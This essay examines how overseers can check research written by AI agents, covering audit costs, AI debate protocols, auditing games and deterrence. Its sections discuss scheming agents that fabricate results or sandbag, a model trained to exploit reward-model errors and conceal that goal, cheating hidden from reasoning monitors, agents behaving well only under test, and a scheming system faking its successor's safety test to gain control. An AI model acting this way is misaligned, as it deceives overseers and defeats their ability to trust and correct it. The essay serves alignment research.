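Nobody seems to have published the hours or money spent on auditing a single AI-written paper. The closest thing to an estimate comes from Kirgis and colleagues, who say they could study only two papers because grading them in depth took experts days. If a review took two eight-hour days at $80 an hour (both guesses), it cost $1,280. Each agent had spent less than $1,500 of its credit, not counting the rented processors for its experiments. On those figures, reviewing the research cost nearly as much as having the model produce it. But the experts were judging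 the quality of the research, and tracing its numbers might take more or less time.

An AI reviewer that reads only the finished paper costs much less, but its verdict is hard to rely on. The reviewing subagent in that study raised many of the experts' objections and never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so its verdicts don't show whether it would accept a good one. The AI reviewers in *BadScientist*, by contrast, were often too lenient.

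Rasheed and colleagues argue that the main effort in checking an AI-written report is tracing which evidence supports which sentence, rather than reading it. They propose measuring this "audit effort" in every evaluation of a research agent. Good records greatly reduce it. If files are labelled, software can easily do the kind of matching that Baggerly and Coombes had to do by brute force.

If a person needs five minutes to trace one number (another guess), tracing all 147 in an average paper takes about 12 hours. The checker could settle 23% of them, which still leaves more than nine hours of work. With thousands of papers, the limited checking capacity that Ma describes would still be a problem. Agents could reduce the work further by inserting numbers into the paper directly from labelled result files instead of retyping them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this to also remove most of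 the misattribution they observed.

These savings depend on developers releasing the records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to reproduce a particular run. With only the code, a checker can rerun the experiment, but the new run may not reveal what happened the first time.

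Somebody also has to read the agent's records. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an agent analysing a collection of climate simulations lost access to one version of a model, substituted another and correctly logged the change. The swap altered what the collection represented, but anyone who looked only at the results would have missed it.

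## Debate and auditing research: overseeing an AI that may deceive

People won't have time to read every record AI research agents leave behind, so most plans for overseeing these agents use other AI systems for part of the checking. The plans assume that an overseer with enough help can judge research it couldn't have produced itself. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and John Wentworth disagree about how safe that assumption is.

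### Christiano and Wentworth

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is Christiano's reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that people couldn't verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research and development, checking is far easier than producing in almost every field. This is one of many disagreements he lists, and he says he states most of them without argument.

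Wentworth replied in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he expects he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. He expects similar unnoticed flaws in alignment research that AI systems do for people who don't know what to look for. He still thinks there is a significant chance of successfully outsourcing most of the work to AI.

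The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Someone who misses a defect in a refrigerator would still find it easier to inspect ten refrigerators than to build one. Checking can be easier than producing and still be too hard to do reliably. How much that matters depends on how much damage a missed flaw can do.

A comment under Wentworth's post comes closer to the problem of fabricated data, describing a paper that claims a certain protein controls inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for clumsily invented data, but one paper doesn't contain enough information to show whether its result is right.

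According to another comment, a producer can stay with material it understands, while a checker has to deal with whatever arrives. Computer programs are an extreme case. It is easy to write a program that stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. An overseer can send back any program whose behaviour isn't obvious and ask for a simpler one. That policy is good for software and proofs, but it doesn't work for measurements, because a simple, clear table of sleep ratings is as easy to invent as a confusing one.

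We can infer little from Christiano's experience or Wentworth's refrigerator about how the effort of fabricating a result compares with the effort of refuting it when the producer is deceptive. Christiano compares checking research with doing it honestly, which takes far longer than faking it. Wentworth's manufacturers neglect flaws that nobody will notice, but they don't design the flaws to get past an inspector.

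### Carlsmith on judging research and its producer

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. People usually do both at once. His example is a detective who hears a detailed, consistent alibi from a suspect. The detective believes it partly because the story holds together and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented anything so consistent, but a superintelligent suspect could have.

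Suppose 90% of honest suspects and 10% of lying ones can give such an alibi. Hearing one then divides the odds of a lie by nine (the likelihood ratio). If 90% of lying suspects can give one too, hearing it leaves the odds unchanged. A research report likewise loses value as evidence when its producer gets better at faking, even if the text of the report stays the same.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's error rate. In ordinary science, people answer vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment supports its interpretation, but they can check their answers against new data and with formal methods. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can only think and argue. He is most optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, because it resembles ordinary science and researchers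 can run experiments on AI models at the speed of a computer. He hopes a great deal of this work would improve the methods for judging conceptual research.

This optimism rests on the good record of fields like physics and biology, but Carlsmith acknowledges that those fields have seldom had to withstand much active sabotage. An AI system that is scheming, meaning that it works towards a hidden goal, might sabotage research in ways designed to go unnoticed long after the task is over. An overseer needs stricter standards for this than for careless work, just as an employer who suspects sabotage reviews code differently from one who expects ordinary bugs. Stapel, working alone, published 55 fraudulent papers under the ordinary standards.

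A scheming system can also withhold good research it could produce, which Carlsmith calls sandbagging. Checking the submitted work for invented numbers would not reveal this.

More recent evidence supports his optimism for work with a clear measure of success. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on AI agents that searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. It scored each method by how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score it closed, so going from 60 to 90 out of 100 would count as 75%. The best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate behavioural audit that used long conversations.

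Retesting a method on another model works like a replication. An agent that fabricates its own benchmark scores couldn't fabricate the results of a test that someone else runs. The retest is easy when the research produces a training method that anyone with the model can apply, but much alignment research doesn't produce one.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are less hopeful in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that research agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if none of them is scheming, because much alignment research involves tasks that lack clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge. They also argue that an overall assessment can be wrong even when every individual result is correct, if it relies on a wrong estimate of how closely the uncertainties are related.

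If five safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If all five rely on the same mistaken assumption, the chance can be as high as 1 in 10. An overseer who wrongly assumes independence may therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of 10,000, even if nobody fabricated any numbers.

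### How debate works

Debate gives the work of refuting to a second AI system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game:

1. Two AI agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and both may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.
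5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

Training rewards the winner of the debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which is nearly the reverse of Brandolini's law. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test in each setting, not as an established fact.

Their best illustration is counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose an agent called Alice says there are 26. Her opponent, Bob, asks her to split the total, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The two numbers have to add up to 26, so at least one must be wrong. Bob knows there are only 10 primes in the upper half and challenges that number. Alice then says there are 6 from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99, and Bob challenges the 5. After at most seven splits, Alice is defending a single false statement,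 perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13 and declares Bob the winner.

The judge has done some addition and checked one number instead of a hundred. A range of a trillion numbers would need about 40 splits, because each split halves the range. The debate can be this short because Bob can tell which half is wrong at every stage.

Computer scientists can describe the gain precisely. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be the judge's verdict on a question *q* after Alice says *x* and Bob replies *y*. Alice wins with perfect play if there is some *x* for which the judge agrees with her for every *y* Bob could choose. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets the judge settle harder questions. With enough rounds, a judge who can only do quick calculations can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes finding perfect play in many board games. The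 proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show that real debaters could play this well.

### What the experiments tested

The first experiment replaced the human judge with an image classifier. Two agents saw a handwritten digit. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a false one that it had chosen in advance, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The liar did much better when it didn't have to commit to a false digit in advance.

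Later experiments used reading comprehension, with mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises two that used questions about the same collection of short stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges a short time to look at the story and found that debate didn't help them. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges but let them ask questions and decide when to stop. Their judges answered 84% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

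Michael and colleagues attributed the different outcome to these design changes. If they are right, debate helps most when the judge knows much less than the debaters. In the 2024 experiment, the debaters were language models that had practised against copies of themselves. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. This result matters because practice could instead have made the debaters better at misleading the judge.

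These experiments all gave both debaters the same trustworthy evidence. The liar in the first experiment could choose a misleading pixel but couldn't change its colour, and the liar in a reading experiment couldn't rewrite the story. The experiments therefore tested whether an opponent can expose a bad argument based on genuine evidence, but none tested an agent that had invented the evidence.

### Obfuscated arguments

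Debate can fail even when the evidence is genuine, if the opponent can't find the error in an argument. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano discovered this in 2020 by having people play both the debaters and the judge. In *Debate update*, they fixed several faults in the original rules, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no fix for this.

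Suppose Alice presents an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Bob knows from other evidence that her conclusion is false, but every step looks equally plausible to him. If the judge has time to check ten steps and Bob picks them at random, there is a 1% chance that they include the wrong one. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding it. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could find the error in seven moves because he could work out the right count for each half, but here he can't tell which half contains the error.

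Letting Bob win by saying "there must be an error somewhere" wouldn't help, because a dishonest Bob could say that about a sound argument. The judge also can't reject every long argument, because some are correct. If an argument has 1,000 steps, each 99.9% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is about 37% (0.999^1,000).

Large numbers provide a real case in which a false conclusion is easy to refute but the error in the argument for it is practically impossible to find. Suppose Alice claims that the product of two secret primes, each several hundred digits long, is itself prime. A standard test quickly shows that she is wrong, without revealing the factors. But if she divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor, Bob has to choose the interval that does. That requires factoring the number, which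 nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

One response is to require the debater to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large computer program, this would mean explaining how every piece of the code works. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols of this kind in which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computing even if the dishonest one uses vastly more. The drawback, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), is that an argument that is short for an AI system can become too long for the system to feasibly write out in human terms.

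### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now only has to give a probability that each is true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits it further. Bob's earlier probability is compared with his new ones at each stage, and with a human judgement of one small step at the end. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she got it wrong.

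The argument of 1,000 steps shows why this helps. Alice divides it into ten blocks of 100. Bob doesn't know where the error is, so he says that exactly one block is bad and that each has a 90% chance of being sound. Alice doesn't know either. She can pick a block and bet that it is sound, which gains her 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses her 0.9 the other time. On average she gains nothing:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

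If Alice splits the block into ten groups of ten steps, Bob gives each group a 99% chance of being sound, and then gives each step a 99.9% chance. Alice still can't show where he is wrong. Under the older rules, if Bob could only guess, he would have reached the bad step in one debate out of 1,000, and Alice would have won the other 99.9%. The new rules stop her from benefiting from an error that neither of them can find.

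Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if she can answer the smaller questions and her argument is stable. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps her average reward low and needs only moderately more computing than she does. This holds even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated.

Stability means that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*, where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. The majority would still support it unless a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, were worthless. If a random quarter of the favourable studies fail,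 each one fails with probability 1/4 and the majority disappears with probability 1, which is four times as high, so *ρ* is 4.

A chain of ten steps that all have to be right is less stable. Each step might fail on a different occasion, so the chain can be ten times as likely to break as a given step is to fail, which makes *ρ* 10. An honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1 / *ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the splitting. With *d* = 3, that is 1/256 for *ρ* = 4 and 1/10,000 for *ρ* = 10. The estimator's computing grows with the inverse square of the differences in reward that the rules have to detect, so the less stable argument needs about 1,500 times as much computing.

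The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts at each split. For ten parts this factor is about a billion, so the theorem is useful mainly for arguments that split into a few parts at a time and rest on plenty of overlapping evidence. The protocol rejects an honest argument that isn't stable, which is safe but may discard good research.

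The theorem had to be corrected. According to a footnote in the July 2026 version, the proof in an earlier preprint failed because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's authors found and repaired the error. This was an honest mistake in a short mathematical argument that specialists were reading closely. The text contained everything they needed to find it.

### When only one side saw the measurement

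Irving and colleagues recognised that debate works only if the evidence revealed to the judge can't be a lie. They observed that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin.

This research on debate implies that debate alone can't detect a competently invented measurement, though it doesn't apply the point to research fraud. Suppose Alice reports that twenty volunteers gave an average sleep rating of 3.25. If she had written 3.27, her opponent Bob could have won by showing that twenty whole-number ratings can't have that average. He can also object that an effect is implausibly large or that the conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers. But if the numbers are consistent, he knows no more than the judge about whether the volunteers existed. Splitting the claim into twenty separate ratings doesn't help, because he can't check any of those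 either.

Prover-estimator debate doesn't remove this limit either. Bob could estimate that each rating has a 2% chance of being invented, but in the last round a person must judge whether a particular rating is genuine, and the proof assumes that this judgement is right. When Alice wrote the only record, the judge has no way to tell whether the rating is genuine.

Debate could still reduce the work if both sides can see a record that Alice didn't control. In an experiment run on a computer, a separate system might record every program the agent starts and every file it produces. Bob could search millions of lines of this record and show the judge the one that contradicts the paper. The claim-to-evidence checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built does a limited version of this search, but it assumes the agent's own result files are accurate.

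The alternative is to let Bob demand a rerun. Suppose a paper reports 40 training runs of 30 minutes each. Repeating all of them takes 20 hours, but repeating only the one Bob disputes takes 30 minutes. If nobody kept the random seed, the judge also has to decide how much of any difference between the original result and the rerun is due to chance.

Bob still needs a reason to choose the right run. If Alice invented one of the 40 and he picks at random, a single rerun has a 2.5% chance of exposing her, which is the same problem as with the 1,000 steps. If she invented 20, one random rerun has a 50% chance of finding a fake and two have a 76% chance. Random reruns therefore work well against an agent that skips most of its experiments but badly against one that changes only the decisive result, although an opponent will naturally check that result first.

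For an experiment with volunteers, the rerun is a replication, with all its costs. A judge could order one only occasionally.

### Auditing the producer

An auditor can also investigate the AI system instead of its report. Carlsmith calls this evaluating the process. Researchers measure how hard this is with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden objective and others try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one at Anthropic in 2025.

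Researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in the automated scoring systems that developers use in training. Its training data described a number of these errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of the errors, and it then began to exploit others as well. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

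Four teams had three days to investigate a model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and used tools that identify concepts inside the model.

If a team had four members who each worked three eight-hour days (a guess), its audit took 96 hours. That is less than a tenth of the time Baggerly and Coombes spent on the Duke signatures. The audit is also done once per model rather than once per result, so an overseer could divide those hours among thousands of papers by the same system.

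The outcome suggests that access matters more than effort, but four teams are too few to show how often such an audit would succeed. Even if the true success rate with full access were only 37%, all three teams that had it would succeed about 5% of the time. The researchers had also planted the objective through the training data that those teams were allowed to search, and an objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents. Outsiders who want to audit a company's model will usually lack full access, as the fourth team did.

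Discovering that a model has a hidden objective raises the prior probability that each of its results is fabricated, though it doesn't show that any particular one is. An anomaly in one of its papers is then much more likely to indicate fabrication, as it is for a human researcher already under investigation.

### Can audits deter an AI?

In the inspection game, faking is unprofitable when the audit rate *p* is at least *G* / (*d*(*G* + *F*)), where *G* is the gain from an undetected fake, *F* is the penalty for a detected one, and *d* is the chance that an audit exposes it. For a scientist, *F* is mostly the loss of a career. An AI system has no career to lose, so the overseer needs another penalty.

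Shutting the system down or retraining it is a penalty only if that would frustrate goals the system has beyond the current task. Otherwise *F* is effectively zero and the formula becomes *p* ≥ 1 / *d*, which no audit rate can satisfy unless audits catch every fake. A system with long-term goals can in principle be deterred, but those goals would also give it a reason to scheme.

Developers can penalise detected fakes during training, which changes the system rather than threatening it. But training may remove only the fakes that the audits can detect. Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which penalising a model for stating bad intentions in its written reasoning hid the cheating but did not stop it.

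Deterrence also fails when one undetected success is enough. A scheming AI system that fakes the decisive safety test of its successor might gain control over what its developer deploys next, whereas someone who fakes an ordinary psychology paper gains only a publication. If the gain *G* is 1,000 and the penalty *F* is 9, the overseer has to audit every result and catch more than 99.1% of fakes, since *G* / (*G* + *F*) is 1,000 / 1,009. If *G* were only 1, catching 10% of fakes would be enough.

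In that situation, an audit is useful only because it may stop the fake before anyone acts on it. If the overseer audits every result and catches 95% of fakes, a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time. If 20 copies of the system each try once, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one fake gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The overseer can reverse this advantage by waiting until every audit is finished before acting on any result, and putting all 20 on hold if one fake is detected. The system then does worse by making more attempts, because the chance that all 20 fakes escape is 0.05^20, which is practically zero. Its best strategy is a single careful fake, which still succeeds 5% of the time. The delay would also hold up honest results, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to skip the wait.

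### Human and AI fabricators

The comparison with human fraud favours the overseer in some ways and the fabricator in others.

| | Human researcher | AI research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | One person, with limited hours | Many copies at once, probably with similar tendencies |
| Records | Notebooks and files, often lost or never kept | Every action can be recorded, if a separate system does it from the start |
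| Repeating the situation | Impossible | Possible, if the developer keeps the model and the starting conditions |
| Penalty | Loss of job and reputation | Retraining or shutdown, which may not deter |
| Witnesses | Colleagues, assistants, participants and suppliers | Often none outside the computer |

Junior colleagues exposed Stapel, and a survey company helped to expose LaCour. An agent that works entirely on a computer has no such witnesses, so evidence of what it did depends on the developer recording its work. But Ding and colleagues found that developers often don't release the records needed to reproduce a run.

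The overseer's largest advantage is repeatability. A developer can give an AI agent the same task as often as it likes, whereas nobody can recreate Stapel's circumstances to see whether he would invent the data again. If an agent fabricates results 2% of the time, 150 trials have a 95% chance of including at least one fabrication. The developer can also use a task whose true answer it already knows, which makes a fake easy to recognise.

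This works for an agent that fabricates out of habit or because it ran out of time. Carlsmith warns that behavioural tests don't work on schemers, because a system that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. The 150 clean trials would then show only how the agent behaves when it expects someone to check. An overseer can make the trials resemble real work, but can't be certain whether the agent can tell them apart.

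After Stapel's exposure, investigators needed more than 14 months to recheck everything he had published. An AI system might produce 10,000 results before anyone caught it, and every copy of it would then be under suspicion. At 28 minutes each, the average for the AI judge in *Into the Unknown*, rechecking those results would take about 4,700 hours of computing, or two days on 100 machines. That is fast, but the verdicts would depend on the choice of judge, as they did for that benchmark.
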